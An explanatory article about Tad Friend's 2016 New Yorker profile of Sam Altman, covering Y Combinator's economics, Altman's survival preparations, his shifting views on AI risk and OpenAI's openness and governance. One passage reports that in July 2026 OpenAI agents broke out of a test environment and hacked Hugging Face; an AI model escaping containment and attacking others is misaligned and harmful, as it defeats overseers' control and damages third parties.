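# Tad Friend's 2016 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny"

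## The profile, its subject and its first readers in 2016

"Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" is Tad Friend's profile of the American entrepreneur and investor Sam Altman in the October 10, 2016, issue of *The New Yorker*. Altman was 31 and ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley company that gives young firms money, training and contacts in return for shares. He had also co-founded OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory then ten months old. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 with Altman as its chief executive, and readers have since returned to the profile to see what he said about dangerous AI before OpenAI had products to sell.

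The article was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, as Adam Lashinsky (2016) noted in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, a column for Fortune. It ran to 13 magazine pages. The question below the online title was whether the head of YC was fixing the world or trying to take over Silicon Valley. News sites were already quoting the article on October 3, so it went online about a week before the cover date.

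This account is based on reviews, news stories and essays that reprinted passages from the profile. Their writers chose those passages for their own purposes, so odd and alarming details are probably more common in them than in Friend's full 13 pages.

Friend has been a staff writer at *The New Yorker* since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". His books include *Lost in Mongolia* (2001), a collection of his articles, and the memoir *Cheerful Money* (2009).

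### Altman in 2016

Altman studied computer science at Stanford for two years, then dropped out with two classmates to work on Loopt, a phone app that showed people where their friends were. Loopt was in YC's first group of companies, in the summer of 2005, according to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), a page that YC posted two weeks before the magazine's issue date. The company raised more than $30 million from investors but never caught on with the public. Green Dot, a financial company, bought it in 2012 for $43.4 million. On this record, Lashinsky called Altman "a modestly successful entrepreneur", which seems fair.

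Altman became a part-time partner at Y Combinator (YC) in 2011, and in February 2014 he succeeded Paul Graham, one of its founders, as president. In the fall of 2016, YC had just widened his job to cover a larger YC Group. He also sat on the board of the discussion site Reddit, where he had persuaded the co-founder Steve Huffman to return as chief executive. The first $21 million for his investment fund, Hydrazine Capital, came mostly from the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman put three quarters of it into YC companies.

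OpenAI was also on this list. Altman's short biography on Y Combinator's page lists his presidency of YC first and his co-chairmanship of OpenAI second. The other co-chairman was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, ran the laboratory day to day, and Altman checked in about once a week through 2017.

Readers can now easily get these proportions wrong. John Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, came across the profile again in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He described it as largely about YC, but on the second reading he was struck by its frequent mentions of OpenAI, which he called "then new and mysterious".

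### How Y Combinator worked

YC is a startup accelerator. Twice a year, it puts a group of young companies, called a batch, through a three-month course. The course ends with Demo Day, when the founders pitch to venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become enormous.

*Approval Extraction Advertised as Production*, a later essay by Benjamin Ross Hoffman attacking YC, quotes long extracts from the profile, including its figures. Thirteen thousand companies applied in 2016 and YC accepted 240, or about one in 54. Friend reckoned this made YC more than twice as hard to get into as Stanford.

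Founders in YC lived cheaply, as YC intended. Graham wrote that a founder's first goal was to become "ramen profitable", earning just enough to live on instant noodles. Jessica Livingston, another of YC's founders, told Friend that YC would turn down a fund's offer of $300,000 to pass on to startup founders, because scarcity forces people to focus. Many of the seventeen partners, who had grown rich on their own startups, drew a salary of only $24,000 and took most of their pay in stock. Friend observed that, by this logic, a company might do better without YC's money too, and that only a fifth of the Inc. 500, a list of the fastest-growing private companies, had raised any outside funding.

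Nearly every company entered YC on the same terms, which valued it at $1.7 million. After Demo Day, the mean valuation was $10 million. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the price of a part, so one percent would have cost $17,000 at the start of the course and an average of $100,000 three months later. The people Friend interviewed disagreed about what caused this almost sixfold increase.

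Paul Buchheit, who had run the latest batches, credited the founders. Facebook had Mark Zuckerberg, he said, and its failed rival MySpace "had a bunch of monkeys". On this view YC is good at spotting people who would have succeeded anyway. That would explain why YC companies are worth a lot, but it is less obvious why the same founders' companies should be worth so much more in March than in January. The explanation works only if $1.7 million was too low in January. It may well have been, because YC offered nearly every company the same price and didn't have to estimate what each one was worth.

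Another possibility is that YC taught founders how to sell. The venture capitalist Chris Dixon, an admirer, said that they were so well coached that they could "reverse-engineer" investors, even telling stories about their own perseverance. Friend found that the pitches in the winter batch followed a formula. A founder likened the company to a famous one (Uber, but for babysitting) or, failing that, said that some industry was broken and the company would fix it. Graham cheerfully admitted that "we help the bad founders look indistinguishable from the good ones." If he was right, the jump in price was partly a mistake by investors.

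YC's defenders could answer that the course made the companies better by getting them to concentrate on growth and drop everything else, including press interviews and cosmetic changes to their code. YC's standard was revenue growth of 10 percent a week, which compounds to about a 142-fold increase in a year. A company that took in $1,000 in its first week would be taking in about $142,000 a week a year later, and about $20 million a week after a second year at that pace. Hardly any company does this, and Friend wrote that rapid growth over a long period is rare.

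The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the jump in valuation. A company that met the target in each of the course's 13 or so weeks would multiply its revenue by about 3.5 (1.10 to the 13th power), but the mean valuation rose by a factor of 5.9. Meeting YC's target every week would therefore not explain the whole rise unless investors also came to pay more for each dollar of revenue. They might have done so because they expected the growth to continue, because they liked the pitch, or because the company now had YC's name attached to it.

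The companies' growth measures are also open to some doubt. Sebastian Wallin told Friend that his security company, Castle, had first counted installations of its product, but the numbers "didn't look good". It switched to counting the accounts it protected, which had grown by roughly 30 percent over the course, and it raised $1.8 million. About 40 percent of those accounts belonged to other YC companies. When Huffman returned to Reddit, he warned Altman not to press him about growth, because he did not control it. He thought that every great startup begins by growing for reasons its founders do not understand.

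Castle's customers fit the explanation Friend thought strongest, which was YC's network. YC had more than a thousand companies by then, and they bought one another's products. Larger firms, notably Facebook, Apple and Google, had acquired 121 YC startups, so a new founder could find former YC people inside most of the companies worth knowing. "YC is its own economy," said Harj Taggar, the co-founder of a YC recruiting company. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, had been through the program with an earlier business and knew what it taught. He asked five friends who had repeated it whether the second time was worth it for the brand and the contacts. All five said yes, which is decent evidence that founders were getting something besides instruction.

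Andy Weissman of the investment firm Union Square Ventures repeated the usual complaint that startups at Demo Day all seem to grow so fast because their users are just other YC companies. He then dismissed it, saying how great it was to have a thousand companies willing to use your product. A captive market helps a young company, but it also makes early growth a poor guide to what customers outside YC will pay for.

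In *Black Swan Farming*, which Hoffman's essay also quotes, Graham wrote that the share of a batch that raised money after Demo Day had no correlation, except perhaps an inverse one, with whether the batch contained a big winner. He also wrote that nearly all the returns came from big winners. By that standard, the rise in price from $1.7 million to $10 million is weak evidence of whether YC was good at its job.

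A better measure is how many billion-dollar companies YC had produced. Enterprise's *The guy refounding one of the world's greatest accelerators* (2016), an item in an Egyptian business newsletter, quoted the profile on this point. A 2012 study had found that almost half of North American accelerators had not produced a single startup that went on to raise venture funding, whereas YC had eleven graduates worth at least a billion dollars each. That record is remarkable, but it does not show how much of it came from choosing good startups and how much from teaching them. Answering that would require knowing what became of the companies YC nearly admitted.

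### The first readers

Several of the first news stories covered little of this. Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help breaking humans out of the computer simulation* (2016), published on October 3, was about a single sentence, in which Friend reported that two billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to break us out of the simulation. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that the world we experience is a computer program. Andrew Griffin (2016) reported the story in the Independent on October 6, in *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists*, and Anna Cafolla (2016) reported it in the style magazine Dazed on October 7, in *Tech billionaires funding ways to break us out of the Matrix*. Business Insider could not name the billionaires, and Griffin acknowledged that it was unclear what form the work took or whether Altman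 was one of the two. A separate Business Insider story was about the supplies that Altman kept in case society broke down.

SFist, a San Francisco news site, was the rudest. Its writer assumed that Altman was new to most readers, and joked that anyone who already knew all about him must work in venture capital. The post presented him as a "slightly stilted savant" who took such a long view that he sometimes overlooked other people. It described OpenAI as a nonprofit with the "vague mission" of stopping the AI that Altman and Musk were creating in their other work from destroying the world. The writer thought the two men were giving themselves a backhanded compliment by believing they had so much power and responsibility.

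SFist had a point about vagueness, though its jibe about vanity is a matter of taste. OpenAI's founding announcement, quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on the blog Slate Star Codex, promised to advance "digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", which rules out very little. But SFist got the arrangement slightly wrong, because OpenAI was itself a laboratory for building AI, not just a guard against AI that its founders were building elsewhere.

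Lashinsky's column for Fortune, on October 18, was both the warmest response and the most exasperated. Lashinsky took about two weeks to read the profile and called it "remarkable", dense, ambitious and "a delightful read". A Fortune colleague, Nicholas Varchaver, had already named it the most pleasurable business feature of its week. But Lashinsky also found it "maddening" that anyone should spend so many words on a 31-year-old futurist. The column's best-known phrase, "simultaneously fascinating and tedious", describes Silicon Valley, which Lashinsky thought ideas like Altman's, delivered "without a trace of irony", made that way. The example was Altman's proposal to pay everyone a stipend once robots do all the work. Lashinsky mentioned AI only briefly, calling Altman a warrior for the human race against AI's destructive potential.

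People who worried about AI for a living, or as a serious hobby, left fewer recorded reactions to the profile. Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2016), a site that mirrors the forum, lists its posts from October 2 to 17 and from October 18 to 30, and none has a title about the profile or a link to *The New Yorker*. Members did share other press coverage of AI that month. They linked several times to Barack Obama's interview on the subject in Wired, and a Newsweek article on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that Google was winning the AI race drew 32 comments. The lack of posts is therefore some evidence that the profile drew little interest there, though not strong evidence. Members could have discussed Altman in the forum's weekly open threads, one of which ran to 220 comments that month, and a list of titles would not show it.

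Some of these people had already given their views on OpenAI in December 2015, when Altman and Musk announced it. Alexander's essay opens with a fable about a cheap atomic weapon that anyone can build at home. The elites, pleased that no country can now monopolize the bomb, send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The essay was criticizing OpenAI's plan to spread the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible, which Alexander feared would spread the danger too.

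## Altman on AI risk and survival preparations, 2016 to 2026

Altman described his survival preparations to the founders of a startup, whom Friend called "the Shypmates", in an exchange that SFist reprinted. When listing his hobbies, Altman said he liked racing cars, flew rented planes all over California and, as "one odd one", prepared for survival. The founders looked bewildered, so he explained that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world would end.

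Altman's friends had three favorite disaster scenarios: the release of a lethal synthetic virus, an AI attack on people, and a nuclear war between countries over scarce resources. Altman said he tried not to think about it too much, but he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks, and a large piece of land he could fly to in Big Sur, a thinly populated stretch of the California coast. Friend added that if a pandemic came, Altman's backup plan was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

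Business Insider asked Altman about this in the same month, and he played it down. He wrote in an email that most of his friends did not think the world was going to end, but they thought technology made it more volatile and left "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". (Tail risk is a small chance of an extreme outcome.) He confirmed that he had the supplies, but said that he kept them for fun and never expected to use them, and that Big Sur was his favorite place anyway. This is consistent with what he told the founders, since people often prepare for disasters they don't expect, but it makes the passage poor evidence that Altman expected a catastrophe in 2016.

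### The bird-flu experiment

The only evidence Altman gave the founders concerned the virus. He said a Dutch laboratory had modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus five years earlier and made it "super contagious". After that, he thought, the chance that someone would release a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years had become "nonzero".

The laboratory was Ron Fouchier's, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spreads between people. In 2011, Fouchier announced that his group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

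"Super contagious" is therefore too strong, because spread between a few caged ferrets does not show that the virus would spread well among people. The ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. The experiment did show that H5N1 could become airborne in a mammal, which some virologists had doubted.

"Nonzero", by contrast, is too weak. The chance was already above zero before 2011, as the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons program for decades. Altman would have done better to say that the experiment raised the chance, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. That depends on how many laboratories do such work, how often they have accidents, and whether anyone wants to release a virus on purpose.

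### Would the supplies help?

The guns and gold are for dealing with other people. Against a virus, the land would probably help most, if Altman reached it before he was infected. Antibiotics do not work on viruses, though they can treat the bacterial pneumonia that sometimes follows flu. After a nuclear explosion, potassium iodide fills the thyroid with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. It does not protect other organs or block other radioactive elements, so clean water and distance would matter more.

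Many of Altman's peers feared other people. The journalist Evan Osnos wrote about wealthy survivalists for *The New Yorker* a few months after the profile, and discussed them in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Osnos found that they thought less about the disaster itself than about what would follow, such as a temporary collapse of government. One of them, Steve Huffman of Reddit, had food, guns and motorcycles for getting out of town. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, disliked the trend. He would ask such people how much they had given to their local homeless shelter, because he thought they should try to remove the causes of the unrest they feared.

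Batteries and water would help if an AI knocked out electricity and payments for a few weeks, as they would after an earthquake, but they would be useless against a system that was much more capable than people and set out to kill them all. Altman conceded this in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Ross Andersen's 2023 article for The Atlantic. He told Andersen of his 2016 remarks about survival preparations, "I wish I hadn't said it", and said that in the worst AI future "no gas mask is helping anyone".

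He repeated the point later in 2023 at a Wall Street Journal event, where an interviewer asked whether he had a bunker. Business Insider reported that he said he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he had underground basements of heavily reinforced concrete, but still nothing he would call a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*. His worry this time was bombs, which reinforced concrete can help protect against.

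In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The bunker, like Altman's guns, was meant to keep people out, because Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection.

### The house in New Zealand

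According to an essay carried by the Pulitzer Center, Thiel applied for New Zealand citizenship in 2011 and the government quickly granted it, but this stayed secret for another six years, so readers of the 2016 profile did not know about it. The essay presents the flight to New Zealand as a plan for any of the three disasters, whereas the passage in SFist mentions it only for a pandemic.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, New Zealand closed its border to nearly everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel could still have entered, but Altman probably could not have if he arrived after the closure. The NZ Herald reported during the pandemic that Thiel's 193-hectare estate at Wanaka was empty and that he had not applied to build on it. So if Friend correctly described the house Altman had in mind, it must have been somewhere else.

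Thiel later tried to build a lodge at Wanaka for up to 30 guests. The local council refused permission and the Environment Court rejected an appeal, the NZ Herald reported. By May 2026 he was considering Argentina as another refuge, according to a report quoted in The Spinoff's *God no longer defend Peter Thiel, please*.

### Altman's statements on AI risk

Altman's blog shows what he feared in 2016 better than his supplies do. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), posted before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, but that a virus was unlikely to kill everyone, while a superhuman machine could.

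Altman thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, caring little about them either way, than to do so because it was evil. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his line about this in *OpenAI #16*, in a long commentary on Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* article about Altman.

Andersen reprinted a less alarming remark on the same subject from the 2016 profile. Altman told Friend that babies take years to learn anything interesting, and that if AI researchers stumbled on the algorithm for a human baby, they would get bored, decide it wasn't working and shut it down. On this view, researchers could be close to a powerful AI without noticing.

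In the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", the other two disasters on his friends' list. A few weeks later, Andersen asked him how likely such a calamity was. Altman had no exact number, but said he was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50", in percent. Taken literally, that could mean anything below about 25 percent, though he presumably meant a figure near 0.5. Even half a percent is one chance in 200, which is high for a risk of human extinction.

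In 2015 Altman had compared a virus and AI as separate threats, but in 2023 he worried that a future AI would make a virus that spread for weeks before anyone detected it and then killed half its victims. He still did not want to slow down. He told Andersen that Americans would be foolish to hold OpenAI back, since authoritarian governments might get ahead, though he did want an international body to oversee AI, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

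Altman's tone was much more optimistic in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 blog post. Jackson (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* that Altman thought humanity was close to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people. "We'll all get better stuff," Altman wrote. He admitted that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. But Farrow and Marantz, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought he now treated the problem as an inconvenience, comparable to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

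But in 2025 Altman also compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. Speaking on a podcast, he imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?" When Von asked him that July whether AI should slow down, he answered that there was a race and that someone else would move if OpenAI did not (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). In November OpenAI warned that superintelligence could bring "potentially catastrophic" risks (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*).

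Altman sounded least worried in Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 investigation, telling them, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Within days, after an attack on his house, he wrote that the public's "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* described this as the first time he had acknowledged such a need.

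Altman went further in September. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, Kahn noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Altman called the essay important, and days later he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg report.

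In a post that month, Altman named two outcomes to avoid: people losing control of AI, and AI giving one person, company or country enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI must be willing to pause, or to hold back a model, until it could make a convincing case that the model was safe.

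On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's written statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moves can still bind, but only if someone other than the company decides when to move it. On the same day, OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it was delaying the start of training on its next model by at least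 six weeks.

### Revision or business interest

One explanation for these changes is that Altman learned something. He told Andersen that as a younger adult he had feared AI would colonize the universe and leave people behind in the solar system, a fear that now struck him as "so naive". The Korean outlet fnnews (2026) gave a similar explanation for his support for a slowdown, saying that he had long been skeptical of the idea and changed his position after the Hugging Face hack.

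The timing of that last change is unclear. Altman and Pachocki had also suggested an international body that could slow AI development, in a post that The Decoder covered a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause. NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief executive made a call of that kind in June. If it was the same call, Altman's position was already changing before the hack.

Mowshowitz holds the other view, that Altman stressed the risks when it was useful to him and played them down when it was not. In 2015 and 2016, fear of AI helped OpenAI recruit, because people would take a pay cut to help make a dangerous technology safe. By 2025, OpenAI had customers and investors to reassure. Mowshowitz's best evidence is that OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, in 2023, but four people who worked on the team or closely with it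 told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 percent. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

Mowshowitz concedes that Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for business, and that OpenAI still does a good deal of alignment work. Altman has also given a reason for cheerfulness that has little to do with evidence or money. Andersen quotes him saying in 2022 that people should plan for the worst but might as well "emotionally feel like we're going to get to the great future". If he follows his own advice, his tone is a poor guide to how likely he thinks a good outcome is.

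Altman's 2026 support for a slowdown seems to count in his favor, because slowing down costs money. He accepted that there would be a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), and OpenAI did pause some training after the hack. But slowing down with all the other leading laboratories would cost OpenAI much less than doing so alone, and it could even protect a company that is ahead.

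OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Altman's words. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (2026), a column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, lists several laws the company had fought, including a California bill on safety standards and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors in September 2026. That same month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. A company can favor audits and still object to a particular bill, but if OpenAI keeps opposing the bills that would require them, Mowshowitz's explanation is the better one.

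## Who would control AI and who would benefit: the 2016 answers and what followed

Altman founded OpenAI partly because he thought nobody could stop AI. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" avoid developing it. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like money if it worked. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that came out during Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

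### The case for another laboratory

Over the next six months the founders developed the argument. They reasoned that somebody would eventually build AI that matched people at nearly everything, and that it could do terrible damage, either because its owner misused it or because nobody could control it. Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, might well build it first, and a company has to make money for its shareholders. The founders concluded that a nonprofit should build it first, or at least keep up, and share what it built.

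OpenAI (2015) made the public version of this case in its launch announcement on December 11. It argued that human-level AI could benefit society enormously or damage it just as much "if built or used incorrectly", so the world would need a leading laboratory that put "a good outcome for all" above its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish, and it would share any patents. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Musk had suggested the large figure. He had told Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever the other donors did not.

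Even if Google would be a bad winner, it does not follow that someone else should join the race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on the site GreaterWrong, argues that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, it became more dangerous once it had a credible close competitor. The essay adds that by publishing its results, OpenAI was helping still more competitors to start, some of them perhaps less careful. More competitors did appear, though they came from OpenAI's own ranks and owed little to its publications. Dario Amodei and other staff left in 2020 to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

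The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, in an abstract that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quoted, that laboratories could probably share their safety methods and goals without harm. He warned that sharing source code and science might make the race to develop AI so close that a laboratory could not take precautions and still win.

Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex illustrates the danger of publishing all AI research with two imaginary researchers. Dr. Good tests an AI until sure it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral would win if they were otherwise evenly matched. The hope was that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and provide a lead, but if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on. Alexander's argument depends on AI jumping quickly from feeble to superhuman (a "hard takeoff")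 and on its being hard to control. He agreed that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

In December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said a single all-powerful AI with nothing to counteract it would be much worse. His answer is reasonable if the villain has the same tools as everyone else and defending is about as easy as attacking, but defending against an engineered virus is probably harder than attacking with one. His answer also doesn't help against an AI that nobody controls, which was Alexander's main fear.

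### How open OpenAI meant to be

Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be "available to everyone". Three weeks after the launch, an acquaintance sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever summarized the objection fairly and accepted much of it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

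This looks bad, and critics have stressed it, but the founders soon shared the reservation with others. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at Wired saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's article *OpenAI*, Altman said in the profile that OpenAI did not plan to release all of its source code, so careful readers of the profile could have known this in 2016.

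The launch announcement may once have included a warning too. Conn (2015) posted a copy in *OpenAI Announced* on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In that copy, the founders wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". Alexander quoted the wording without "safely" six days after the launch, so if OpenAI cut the word, it probably did so within the week.

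OpenAI then became less open, much as Sutskever had expected. It held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 but disclosed little about how the model worked. Fortune (2023) reported complaints from critics including Musk, who said he had chosen the name OpenAI because the laboratory was meant to be open source. Secrecy may have made misuse harder, but it also protected a product, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

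In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and to do it before the rival company Stability did. His reasons, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, were that a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In 2015 Altman had wanted many AIs to keep one another in check, but he was now proposing to give one away so that there would be fewer.

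Competition later pushed Altman toward open models. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with an open model, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed (Fortune, 2025). That spring he promised OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2. Users would be able to run and modify it but not see its training data, according to a later Fortune story (2025). OpenAI released the model in August.

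### Who gets to decide

Giving people access to AI does not give them a say in what its makers do next. In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that the two of them govern the project with Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious how to do that, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk wrote back, "Agree on all". By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The board would have to consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

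Within days of OpenAI's launch, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, said it aimed at a good outcome for all, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (article excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Some of the backers were known libertarians, and the public might not share their views.

Altman made the same point against himself, in ruder terms, when he spoke to Friend. He said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. If he weren't in on the project, he explained, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the full remark in *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?*

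Philosophers would call this a problem of legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions for other people, which is different from deciding well. If a stranger reorganized your savings without asking, you could fairly object even if you ended up richer. OpenAI's founders expected to affect everybody, including people who would never use their products and so couldn't protect themselves by switching to another company. So Altman was conceding quite a lot. Even if he and his co-founders were as careful and well-meaning as they believed, other people would still be entitled to ask who had chosen them.

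In 2016, OpenAI's work hardly seemed to require governance by representatives from around the world. According to a passage of the profile that Gruber quoted, one of its immediate goals was a household robot that could set and clear a table. A longer-term goal was a system that could pass for human in conversation. Brockman also admitted in the profile that the overall aim was "a little vague". That vagueness makes it more important who sits on the board, because the directors have to decide what the aim means.

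OpenAI never set up an elected board, which would also have been very hard to do. It would have needed a list of voters, some way to reach people in countries without free elections, and directors willing to let the winners overrule them. Marcus counts this as a broken promise, which is slightly too strong because Altman described it as a plan. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help choose the rules for AI, but the company still made the decisions. When it formed a new safety committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, asked what had happened to letting wide swaths of the world elect a board.

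Altman answered differently in 2025, when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson suggested that AI might give him more power than any living person. *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* (Cooperman, 2025) reports that Altman said he used to worry a lot about the concentration of power but now expected "a huge upleveling of people". He may be right that AI will make everyone more capable, but people could still have no vote on what OpenAI builds.

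### From nonprofit board to for-profit company

The founders soon fell out over which of them would control OpenAI. In 2017 they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers, more than donors were likely to give. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), everyone including Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, and Musk then demanded most of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever would have let him control it for two or three years, but they insisted that no one person should end up with "absolute control of AGI". A message to Musk, in the trial exhibits collected by Tech Emails, shows that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but they did not want one under Musk either. Musk resigned as co-chairman in February 2018.

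OpenAI published that history while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong incentive to choose emails that hurt him. But Mowshowitz, who distrusts Altman, also finds Altman's account of the break more accurate than Musk's.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return only up to a limit, set at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. If an early investor's $10 million stake earned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity, with no obligation to put investors first.

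Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, thought the arrangement undervalued the nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in 2026 that notes from the meeting record him voting against it, while OpenAI's minutes record him abstaining. They also reported a dispute about Microsoft's 2019 investment. OpenAI had pledged in its charter to stop competing with any careful laboratory that was close to building AGI and to help it instead, which was OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it was fueling a race. Amodei discovered that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the pledge hard to keep. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

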